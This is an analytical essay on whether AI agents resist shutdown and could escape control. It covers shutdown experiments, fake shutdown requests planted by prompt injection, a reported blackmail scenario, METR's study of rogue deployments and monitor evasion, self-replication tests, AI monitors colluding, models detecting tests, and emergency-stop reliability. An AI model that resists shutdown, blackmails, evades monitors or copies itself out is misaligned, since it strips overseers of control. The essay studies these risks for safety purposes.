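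An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reproduced the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. The team used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command that would shut it down. In the original setting, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Many of the failures were attempts to submit its answers early or save its work, so the other 93% shouldn't be read as a rate of sabotage. When Gemini was warned in advance that it must allow shutdown, it complied in 84% of runs.

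The team then read Gemini's reasoning from the runs where it failed to comply. Gemini repeatedly referred to the unfinished maths problems. In some runs it also issued no command at all, apparently because it thought doing nothing was the way to accept a shutdown. The team rewrote the instructions to state that shutdown took priority over everything else and that complying meant running the command. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 when told that the shutdown would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown message came only after they had submitted their answers.

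The last two results are hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. Such a drive should produce more resistance to being wiped and replaced than to being paused, and finishing a maths test should not satisfy it. Palisade's title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, also attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks.

These results are only partly reassuring. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most. Even in DeepMind's version of the experiment, Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than DeepMind's. Small differences in wording therefore matter a lot, and an operator can't easily tell in advance which wording will work. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

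### Newer models, and a way to check who is asking

All of those models are old by the standards of late 2026. The best recent evidence comes from *ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026). They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to shut down, and let a model respond. Two sets of recordings came from standard coding tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. The third, SWE-chat, consists of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The team ran 63,000 trials, covering seven models, 50 tasks from each set, six kinds of request and ten places to interrupt.

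Earlier experiments had mostly ignored the possibility that a message telling an agent to stop might not come from its operator. It might instead be a *prompt injection*, which is text that an outsider trying to control the agent has planted in material it reads. An outsider could easily sabotage an agent that obeyed every such message. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a way to check a digital signature on the request before deciding whether to stop, postpone or refuse.

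When the models could check whether a shutdown request was real, they failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. The team also ran a smaller version on the two coding tests without the check, and planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read. The check affected the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
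|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The clearest case is Fable 5, which ignored almost a quarter of the requests without a signature but none of the signed ones. It also stopped for only one of the 32 fake requests, so much of what looks like resistance in the middle column may be sensible caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite weakness, usually stopping for whoever asked.

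Uncertainty about the sender does not explain all the failures, since 61% of those on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. In one trial, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because a finished fix was still "unsubmitted". In another, it was warned that it had nearly used up its computing budget and must stop, and it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Some of these failures are trivial. In about a fifth of those on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

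Even a low rate of noncompliance matters when a company runs many agents. If 0.3% of agents ignore a request to stop, about 30 out of 10,000 will keep working. People can usually end those processes without the agents' cooperation, but they have to notice them first. Most of the models that failed to comply on the coding tests carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

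This experiment does not measure some important things. The models' commands on the coding tests never ran, and a model that answered "terminate" may not have ended anything. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a request would score as perfectly compliant. The only goals at stake were those in the task, whereas the most worrying case is a model that has picked up some other goal in training.

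### Telling the explanations apart

There are at least five explanations for these models' behavior. They make different predictions, and more than one may be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is trying to finish its task | It stops readily once the task is complete or cancelled | It gives up its task in order to stay on |
| The instructions are unclear | It stops when told that shutdown comes first and how to comply | It carries on after a clear order |
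| It doubts who is asking | It stops once it can check the sender | It carries on after a successful check |
| It is playing a role, or treating the scene as a puzzle | It resists mainly in staged scenes | It resists as often in ordinary work |
| It has learned a drive to keep running | It resists when it has nothing left to do | It stops whenever no task is at stake |

The explanation with the most support is that models resist shutdown because their task is unfinished. DeepMind's models always stopped once they had handed in their answers. In the main trials run by Biyani and colleagues, models obeyed a request to stop most often when it said that the team behind the task had cancelled it, which leaves nothing to finish. This was true on all three sets of recordings. On SWE-chat, the models disobeyed that request in 0.3% of trials and a plain order to stop in 2.7%. Biyani and colleagues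 also used another model to label the reasons that models gave for failing to comply. On SWE-chat, models put the task first in 26% of the failures and said that it was nearly finished in 8%, though a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong.

Role-play is a harder explanation to assess. The best-known demonstration of shutdown resistance is a 2025 experiment on Anthropic's Claude 4, which Thorstad recounts. The model had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario resembles fiction, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may continue it as a story would. The maths experiment has a related problem. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown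 was the real challenge. There were fewer failures when Gemini had an advance warning, but 89% of them included this reasoning.

A rough comparison suggests that resistance to shutdown isn't only an artefact of staged scenes. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how much each transcript looked like a test. The SWE-chat trials looked about as realistic as a sample of transcripts from genuine use, while the SWE-bench trials were easy to recognise as tests. Yet models failed to comply somewhat more often on SWE-chat. The comparison is rough because the two sets of trials used different software and scoring rules.

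Fortune (2026) reported in April that models acted to protect other models from shutdown in experiments by researchers at the University of California. Imitation of people might also explain this behavior. The researchers suggested that models may have learned from human data the instinct to save loved ones and even strangers. Self-preservation can't directly explain the behavior, because the model's own survival is not at stake. The instrumental argument could explain it only where the other model was useful to the task.

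A learned drive to keep running would be the most worrying explanation, because it would persist after the task ended. Training could plausibly produce one, since systems sometimes come to value the means as well as the end. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys, and when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. A system that always had to stay on to earn its rewards might come to value staying on in the same way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another route, in which people want an agent to shut itself down but training has led it to treat each step towards shutdown as rewarding in itself. The agent may then do best by staying on and taking such steps forever.

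None of these experiments has found clear evidence of such a drive, but few were well designed to find one. Stopping when idle is weak evidence against it, since a mild drive might give way to a clear instruction. A better test would make staying on conflict with finishing the task, for example by giving the model a task it could complete only by shutting itself down. If the model held back, a drive to finish the task could not be the reason. Testers could also increase how much of its task a model must sacrifice to resist shutdown, as in Thornley's Third Theorem, and see how much it would give up to keep running. Biyani and colleagues suggest letting models influence whether anyone sends a shutdown request, and testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

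### Resistance as a side effect of training

Developers may also make a model more resistant to shutdown by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched automatically for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. One of the eight behaviours they looked for was resisting shutdown, which meant that the model argued, bargained or tried to make the user feel guilty when told that someone would shut it down or replace it. Across all eight behaviours, the search found 6,575 datasets, each with roughly 150 examples.

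For a study with human experts, the team picked 64 of the datasets, eight for each behaviour, and tested them for all eight behaviours. About 43 of them (67%) made the model more resistant to shutdown, although only eight of the 64 came from a search for datasets with that effect.

Ye and colleagues offer a mundane explanation for this result. The original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals. Training on almost any of these datasets made it more willing to engage, and some of its answers then counted as resistance. The original model also scored very low, so a small rise was enough for a dataset to qualify. The experiment tested single conversational replies from a small model, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent would act to avoid being shut down.

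When machine-learning researchers read the examples in a dataset and named a behaviour it would cause, they were right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer therefore can't rely on reading the training data to find out whether new training has made a model less likely to stop when told to, and has to test the model again afterwards.

### From some situations to catastrophic ones

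People who cite these experiments often move quickly from a model that finished its maths problems to one that humanity cannot stop. Thorstad divides that move into three claims:

1. Some leading AI systems today resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too, in some situations.
3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

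Thorstad thinks that few sceptics will dispute the first two claims, and that the evidence gives little support to the third. Palisade's models were solving maths problems, and no serious harm would have resulted if they had continued. It was one study of one task, and once the instructions mentioned shutdown, Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining resistance. DeepMind then showed that even clearer instructions could eliminate the resistance in the models it tested. Thorstad also argues that a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have, so only an agent with very little concern for people would continue after an emphatic warning.

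The paper dates from June 2026. The ShutdownMod results from October cover more tasks and newer models, so the first claim no longer depends on a single experiment. They also show that most of the newest models nearly always stop when they can verify the request. But they are no better than Palisade's work as evidence of what a model would do when its actions were about to cause great harm.

Defenders of the third claim have several replies. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that clear instructions fix only one behaviour at a time. On this view, the models had followed the reasoning that Omohundro described, and they stopped because instructions currently outweigh it. The commenter expected that reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the investigators answered that the results showed only a narrow version of the reasoning, in which a model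 avoids shutdown because it would block the task at hand, and gave no sign of a general tendency to stay on. The commenter saw no real difference, since a model that noticed how many tasks shutdown would block would arrive at the general version by itself. Researchers could test whether training on longer tasks strengthens the reasoning by giving the same model the same shutdown requests before and after that training.

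A defender can also argue that the agent might not recognise that its work was leading to disaster. An order to stop would then look like any other interruption, and the agent's behaviour on ordinary tasks would be a fair guide to its response. Thorstad answers that people could explain the danger and insist. The ShutdownMod results give some reason to doubt that this would be enough, because an agent's concern for people could make a difference only if it believed the warning. One of the six requests said that a live service was down and that the agent must stop at once to free up resources. Models ignored this urgent request more often than a notice that the task had been cancelled, and the models that ignored it usually questioned whether it was genuine.

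Still, Thorstad is right that the third claim is much less well supported than the first. This may not weaken the case for securing shutdown early, because the third claim is that catastrophic resistance is *likely*, and people take precautions against many unlikely dangers. Researchers have yet to test whether models obey shutdown orders more reliably as the stakes rise. They could place a model in a simulation realistic enough that it did not recognize it as a test, gradually increase the apparent harm from its task, and send verified orders to stop at different points. If models obeyed more reliably as the harm increased, that would be the best evidence yet for Thorstad's view. If they did not, the results from ordinary coding tasks would look much more worrying.

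## Whether AI systems could resist being shut down

A model that ignores an order to stop has not escaped it, because its operators can still end the process themselves. To prevent that, an AI system would need abilities that people can test separately:

- *starting*: beginning to run without permission
- *hiding*: staying unnoticed while it runs
- *surviving*: continuing to run once people are actively trying to stop it

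METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a *rogue deployment* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. One copy of a model working overnight on a company's spare chips would count, as would ten thousand copies spread across several countries.

The ability to survive bears most directly on shutdown. Agents that can start and hide but not survive are a serious security problem, but people can still stop them once they are found. If agents can also survive, finding them is no longer enough. Hiding still matters because people won't try to stop a deployment they haven't noticed, and the longer agents stay hidden, the more time they have to prepare for discovery.

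Testers can measure each ability. For starting, they can measure how often attempts succeed and how many copies end up running. For hiding, they can count the days before anyone notices, as long as they also state whether anyone was looking. For surviving, they can measure how long it takes to end the last copy after the decision to stop the agents. These figures depend on the company's defences as well as on the model, so agents that could survive for a week at one company might last ten minutes at another. They also depend on the number of copies, since one copy is easier to hide than a thousand but can do far less.

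### METR's study of four companies

The best evidence on these abilities comes from a pilot study that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents and how quickly their models were improving. Internal models matter because a company may use a model for some time before outsiders can test it, and because AI companies have the large stocks of chips that a rogue deployment would need.

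METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and keep it going. Means and opportunity make up the ability to resist. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR's later *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific about what "robust" means.

| Ability | METR's finding for February and March 2026 |
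|---|---|
| Starting | Agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment |
| Hiding | Agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company |
| Surviving | Agents could not make a deployment withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down |

Both reassuring findings depend on the company trying hard. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and let the test continue, which was well short of a high-priority effort.

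METR assessed AI agents' capabilities partly through six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. When agents could easily check their progress, as in rewriting a program or looking for security flaws, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. David Rein, a METR researcher, drew up 32 strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, 16 that would work and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did barely better than chance at telling them apart, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

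Rein also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been reading Rein's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models had to reason in words to do hard tasks, which made this kind of monitoring likely to work. Rein judged that an agent could obtain enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. The agent would then have to take many actions to achieve much, and Rein expected Anthropic to notice within days or at most weeks.

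METR has less direct evidence for its finding on whether agents could survive a shutdown attempt. Its list of evidence includes no trial in which a company tried to shut down a hidden set of agents while somebody worked to keep them running. METR seems to have inferred from the agents' poor judgement and poor stealth that they would fail. This is reasonable, but a timed trial would be stronger evidence.

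The terms of the study also limit it. Any company could withdraw unannounced until it approved the release of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another joined and then left. METR let the companies redact non-public information and disclosed the redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly establish and that had little bearing on the result. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions. Unlike with some of METR's earlier evaluations, though, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

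The study's scope leaves a larger gap. Agents in a rogue deployment are by definition running without permission, so the conclusion doesn't cover agents that undermine human control indirectly while doing their assigned work. For instance, an agent might do safety research slightly badly or persuade its operators that they don't need to stop it. Even agents that could not survive a determined shutdown for an hour might make people less able or less willing to begin one.

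METR tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026 but does not appear to have published a second round by early December. The best public assessment of whether agents could survive a shutdown therefore covers models from about nine months ago.

### When the safeguard is the model's own weakness

Anthropic's assessments of its own models have become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers models up to 15 July, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low.

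METR examined that rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

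This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but could not check the systems it described. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run undetected through all of a model's behaviour. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic claims only to be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Better models most directly undermine the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic says this claim could fail if its models already have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or if the relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. Without the claim, Anthropic's case would depend on the alignment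 training and safeguards that METR's reviewers found less convincing.

Reassurance based on a model's incompetence lasts only until a more competent model arrives. By contrast, a rule that two people must approve access to the model weights remains in force, even if the better model is more likely to find a way around it. Developers are also working hard to make models more competent, because the planning and judgement that agents lacked in METR's tests are among the things customers most want.

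AI systems could quickly become able to resist shutdown. As 80,000 Hours explains METR's reasoning, agents that wanted to spread and avoid shutdown for weeks would have to get a long series of steps right, and a single mistake could expose them. If, for illustration, this took 50 steps, each with the same independent chance *e* of an error, and any error made the attempt fail, the agents would succeed with probability (1 − *e*)⁵⁰.

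| Chance of an error at each step | Chance of getting through all 50 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

On a task with many steps, an agent that improves from one error in 20 steps to one in 100 can go from nearly always failing to succeeding more often than not. Evaluators who recorded only whether it succeeded would see a long run of failures and might conclude that it was far from succeeding. They would have to measure its error rate per step to see the change coming.

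Defenders can add checks to lengthen the chain of steps that agents must complete to resist shutdown. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, agents have only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without one. Real errors are not independent, and agents can recover from some of them. The calculation is still a good argument for many different checks, provided that an agent cannot get past several of them with the same trick.

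A company that runs thousands of agents gives them many opportunities to resist shutdown. An attempt with an 8% chance of success, made ten times, has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. But each failure may alert the company, which can then make the next attempt harder. So the danger from repeated attempts depends a good deal on whether staff investigate the early failures.

Assessments also take time to write, so one that depends on what models can't do may be out of date when people first read it. METR published its study of the four companies in May, two months after the window closed. Its October review appeared three months after the last date Anthropic's risk report covered, and Anthropic had released a newer model, Opus 5, in the meantime.

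More frequent testing would help, but the tests are becoming less informative. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that a test that a model nearly always passes can't show how much more the model could do. In the spring, the best models already completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

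### Copying the weights and finding computers to run them

An AI company controls the chips and electricity that agents running inside it depend on. To escape that control, the agents would need to set up a working copy of themselves somewhere else, which researchers call *self-replication*. This requires a copy of the model weights and computers that can run them.

Storing a copy of an AI model is much easier than running it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it at a useful speed normally requires holding all of it in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would fill most of an eight-chip server. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, although companies also rent them out by the hour. The leading developers don't publish the size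 of their best models, which may need more memory than this.

Researchers have tested AI models' ability to self-replicate since at least 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, the evaluation team that later became METR found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown outside the laboratory. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, made by Meta and Alibaba, had created separate working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. But the models were on a machine that already held their weights and could run them, so they only had to copy files and start a program, which is the easier part of self-replication.

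The UK's AI Security Institute built a broader set of tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. It covers obtaining money, computing power and the model's weights, starting a copy on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine of the 20 groups. Models could set up rented computers and copy weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that computing companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would last.

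By December 2025 the institute was reporting success rates of about 60% on its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% in 2023. It still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. Those tests predate the models now in use, which are much better at long tasks and at finding security flaws, so their success rate would probably be higher than 60%. But success on separate tasks does not show that a model could do them all in sequence while people tried to stop it.

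The weights have some protection. In May 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI both required two people to approve access to them, so an agent using one employee's permissions would still need another person's approval. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, the essay *…but have the weights left the server?* called on OpenAI to demonstrate that its agents had not copied their weights to another computer, though it did not consider this very likely. OpenAI would find it hard to prove that no copy had been made, since no search covers every machine.

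A lack of computing power would probably limit an escaped model more than the difficulty of copying its files. Copies outside the developer's control need money, accounts and a steady supply of chips, and the businesses that provide these can cut them off. A large provider would be more likely to notice thousands of copies among its customers than a single one. An escaped model would also fall behind newer models unless it could improve itself. Agents that stayed inside an AI company would avoid most of these problems and might gain access to each new model as the company built it. A rogue deployment inside the company could therefore be more dangerous than an escape, even though the company has more ways to end it.

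### How soon the margin might close

METR expected in May that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust "in the coming months". Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the study of the four companies with Hjalmar Wijk, gave a more specific estimate at the end of August, after helping to investigate the July incident. Cotra wrote that leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company in six months (the end of February 2027), according to Platformer.

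Cotra saw non-public evidence in both investigations, and so is unusually well placed to judge. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to only secure the environments where companies test agents. Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they are still motivated to cheat, will look for any remaining holes.

But the forecast doesn't imply that a deployment would survive being discovered. A deployment could be covert and persistent because nobody had looked for it properly, and then end within an hour of its discovery. The July incident also supports the date only indirectly, since Cotra was most alarmed by how the agents behaved, including the scale of their cooperation and their deceptiveness. The six-month figure also depends on Cotra's existing view that capabilities would keep advancing extremely fast.

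Cotra's remark that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" is even harder to use as evidence, because nobody has defined a scale for measuring how close an incident comes to takeover. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, took a calmer view, telling Scientific American that this was not really a case of AI running amok.

Cotra (2026) gives a more basic reason for doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine or seize control, she writes, and it is hard to put confident limits on the risk even over a few months. The main uncertainty is whether AI will suddenly start improving itself much faster. This is equally a reason to distrust both a forecast of six months and any certainty that it will take five years.

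In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If AI is speeding up AI development, estimates based on past trends will overstate the time left before AI systems can resist shutdown.

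Outsiders can't easily check how far this has gone. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen all of that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

Defences may also improve. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to work on safety. Anthropic has also been fixing the weaknesses that Rein found. Six months of serious security work could offset some of what agents gain from progress over the same period.

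If agents take twice as long as Cotra expects, the date becomes the end of August 2027, still before the planned signing of the Manchester Compact.

METR could improve on these forecasts by adding a timed shutdown trial to its next study. With a company's consent, a red team (people who play the attacker) could start a harmless set of agents inside a sealed copy of the company's systems, without telling the staff who respond to incidents. METR would record how long the staff took to notice the agents and how long the agents kept running once the staff began trying to stop them. Repeating the trial every few months with the newest models would show how quickly the margin was shrinking and whether better defences were slowing the decline.

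## What makes an emergency stop reliable

Chemical plants, oil rigs and nuclear reactors have emergency stops that may sit idle for years and then have to work the first time. Engineers rate such a stop by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it will fail when needed. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also defines it as the average share of the time that the stop is out of order. At 5%, a stop is broken without anyone knowing it for about 18 days in an average year.

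### Why untested switches decay unnoticed

An emergency stop can stay broken for months without anyone noticing until an emergency, whereas people who use a light switch every evening find out at once when it breaks. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of a hidden failure keeps growing until a test reveals the fault and somebody repairs it.

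Suppose hidden failures occur at a steady rate of λ a year and staff test the stop every τ years. The chance that it has failed is close to zero just after a test and about λτ just before the next one. The average over the interval is the standard approximation for a single means of stopping, or *channel*:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

If an emergency stop switch develops a hidden failure once every ten years on average, it has about a 5% chance of failing when needed if it is tested yearly, and about a 0.4% chance if it is tested monthly. These figures are approximations, calculated as half the failure rate times the interval between tests, and they are accurate only when the rate times the interval is small. If nobody ever tests the switch, the chance that it has failed reaches 39% after five years and 63% after ten.

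The rate of 0.1 is only an illustration. One component in Lundteigen and Rausand's examples has a hidden failure about once in 57 years. Stops for AI agents may well fail more often, because they consist largely of software and permissions that staff change frequently. AI companies do not appear to publish figures on how often their stops fail.

### Adding a second channel

An obvious improvement is a second channel, so that either one can stop the system alone. If the two fail independently and staff test them at the same time, the formula becomes

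(λτ)²/3

which gives about 0.3% with yearly tests. But channels are rarely that independent. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several safeguards at once, such as a bad software update or a technician's mistake repeated on both channels. Engineers often assume that a fraction β of failures have a common cause, and treat these as one extra component on which the whole stop depends. For two channels, Lundteigen and Rausand's method gives

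((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

If a tenth of failures are common-cause, the result is about 0.8%.

| Arrangement | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 0.4% |
| Two channels, fully independent | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| Two channels, a tenth of failures common-cause | 0.8% | 0.04% |

Common causes account for about two-thirds of that 0.8%. A third channel would lower the total to about 0.5%, and further channels would hardly lower it. More frequent testing still helps, because it also shortens the time a common-cause failure stays hidden.

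Repair time also affects how reliable a stop is. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) shows that IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety equipment, adds the average repair time to half the test interval in its term for common-cause failures. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with two very reliable channels, yearly tests and repairs that take a month. Hidden failures leave the plant unprotected for about 0.003% of the time. Running the plant with both channels disconnected during repairs adds about 0.15%, more than fifty times as much, while stopping the plant during repairs adds nothing. An AI company could likewise pause its agents whenever their emergency stop is out of service.

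A nuclear reactor at Salem, New Jersey, had two circuit breakers, either of which could shut it down by cutting the power that held up its control rods. On 22 February 1983 an automatic signal should have opened both, but neither opened, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Investigators looked into why the operators had stepped in but didn't notice that both breakers had failed. On 25 February both failed again, and the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the same part in each breaker.

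The manual control worked because it also used a different mechanism to open the breakers. In the NRC's model of the reactor, the first breaker has a 0.15% chance of failing, but if it fails, the second has a 19% chance of failing too. This makes a double failure more than a hundred times as likely as it would be if the breakers failed independently.

### When the failures are not random

These formulas treat failures as random, which is doubtful even in an ordinary plant. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook used in the Norwegian oil industry, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) distinguish wear from *systematic* failures, which come from mistakes in design, installation or operation. Systematic failures can disable several components at once, and some never show up in tests. For example, a valve with a weak motor may close in a test but not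 against the pressure of a real emergency. Manufacturers' predicted failure rates are often a tenth or less of what operators have seen, partly because they leave out such failures.

An intelligent opponent is a bigger problem for the model, because records of how often controllers wear out don't predict attacks. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how attackers got into the emergency-shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. The US government blames a Russian state research institute. The attackers' software could have prevented a safe shutdown, but it contained bugs. Several safety controllers detected a fault and the plant shut itself down, which led investigators to the attack.

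A capable AI system could likewise cause a failure, and could time it for when people most needed the stop. It could also disable both channels together, in which case β in the formula rises to 1 and the second channel adds nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but once in ten if their failures always coincided. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and does not cover emergency stops, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

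The system could also behave well only during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because people had programmed them to cheat. Perez contrasts this with AI agents, which might work out such a scheme themselves. The AI Security Institute has already found that GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected when it was being tested.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is able and inclined to disable two channels when it matters, and that otherwise the channels fail at the rates in the last row of the table. The total probability of failure on demand is then 5.7% with yearly tests and 5.0% with monthly ones. Moving from yearly to monthly tests made the stop almost eighteen times as reliable against random faults, but here it makes little difference. Reducing the 5% would help the company far more.

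### Putting the stop out of the system's reach

The best way to reduce the risk that an AI system disables its emergency stop is to make sure the stop does not run through anything the system can alter. For industrial plants, the FBI recommends putting safety equipment on its own network, locking the controllers in cabinets, and using one-way links wherever other software needs their data. An AI company could run its stop on separate machines with separate accounts, and have it act on things the system depends on but does not control, such as network connections, credentials and electricity. If the stop has two channels, they should work differently. When one ends processes through software and the other cuts the power, a single method is less likely to defeat both.

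This condition is hard to meet, because an agent can affect a stop indirectly. It may have written some of the stop's code, or it may run the service that alerts the staff on call. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a typical AI company, pieced together from public documents, whose coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and could technically try to change it. As agents add more code and documentation, staff also come to judge what is normal partly by the agents' own work.

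AI monitors may share weaknesses with the agents they watch, and the same analysis lists collusion between the two as a recognised risk. So a stop that triggers only when an AI monitor raises the alarm depends on a system much like the one it is supposed to stop.

Instructing the model to allow shutdown fails this condition completely, because the model itself has to carry out the instruction. Perez notes that in Palisade's experiments most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally outrank a user's message. Training a model to accept shutdown may still be worthwhile, but it should not count as one of the channels.

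### Testing on live systems

A stop that works in a laboratory may fail on the live service, which has more copies, connections and customers. Staff therefore need to practise stopping live agents in the middle of real work. These drills also address part of the problem that agents may behave well only during tests. If a drill cuts the power to live servers without warning, the agents on them stop whether or not they would have cooperated.

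Live tests are expensive, but they don't have to stop everything at once. Plants sometimes move a valve part of the way to check that it is not stuck, which Hauge and colleagues count as testing for a fraction of the ways it can fail. An AI company could stop a different group of servers every week and the whole service less often. It should test each channel separately, because at Salem a successful manual shutdown hid the failure of the automatic one. It should also test after every important change, such as a model upgrade, because the new model can behave in ways the monitors were not set up to catch.

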